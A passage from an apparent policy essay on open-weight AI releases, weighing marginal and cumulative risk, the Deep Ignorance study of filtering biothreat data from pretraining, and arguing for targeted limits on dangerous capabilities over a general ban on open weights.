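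Much of the disagreement is about how much a release adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly exceed earlier open models in biology but did not substantially advance what such models could do. By that reasoning, withholding it would have prevented little harm. But every developer can use this argument. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, releases that each look reasonable can add up to a large increase in risk.

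Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from a model before they publish it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of the subject and made it harder to train that knowledge in later, without hurting performance on unrelated tasks. The models could still use such information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtering may also work less well for hacking, because attacking software requires much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

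The evidence supports limits on particular dangerous abilities better than a general ban on open weights. The app for nurses in Zanzibar and the tests on confidential survey data used models small enough to run on a tablet or a single graphics card, and these are far less capable than the models most in dispute. Delaying the open release of the few most capable models would do such users little harm at first. A permanent delay would harm them more, because today's most capable open models also provide techniques and training data for tomorrow's small ones.
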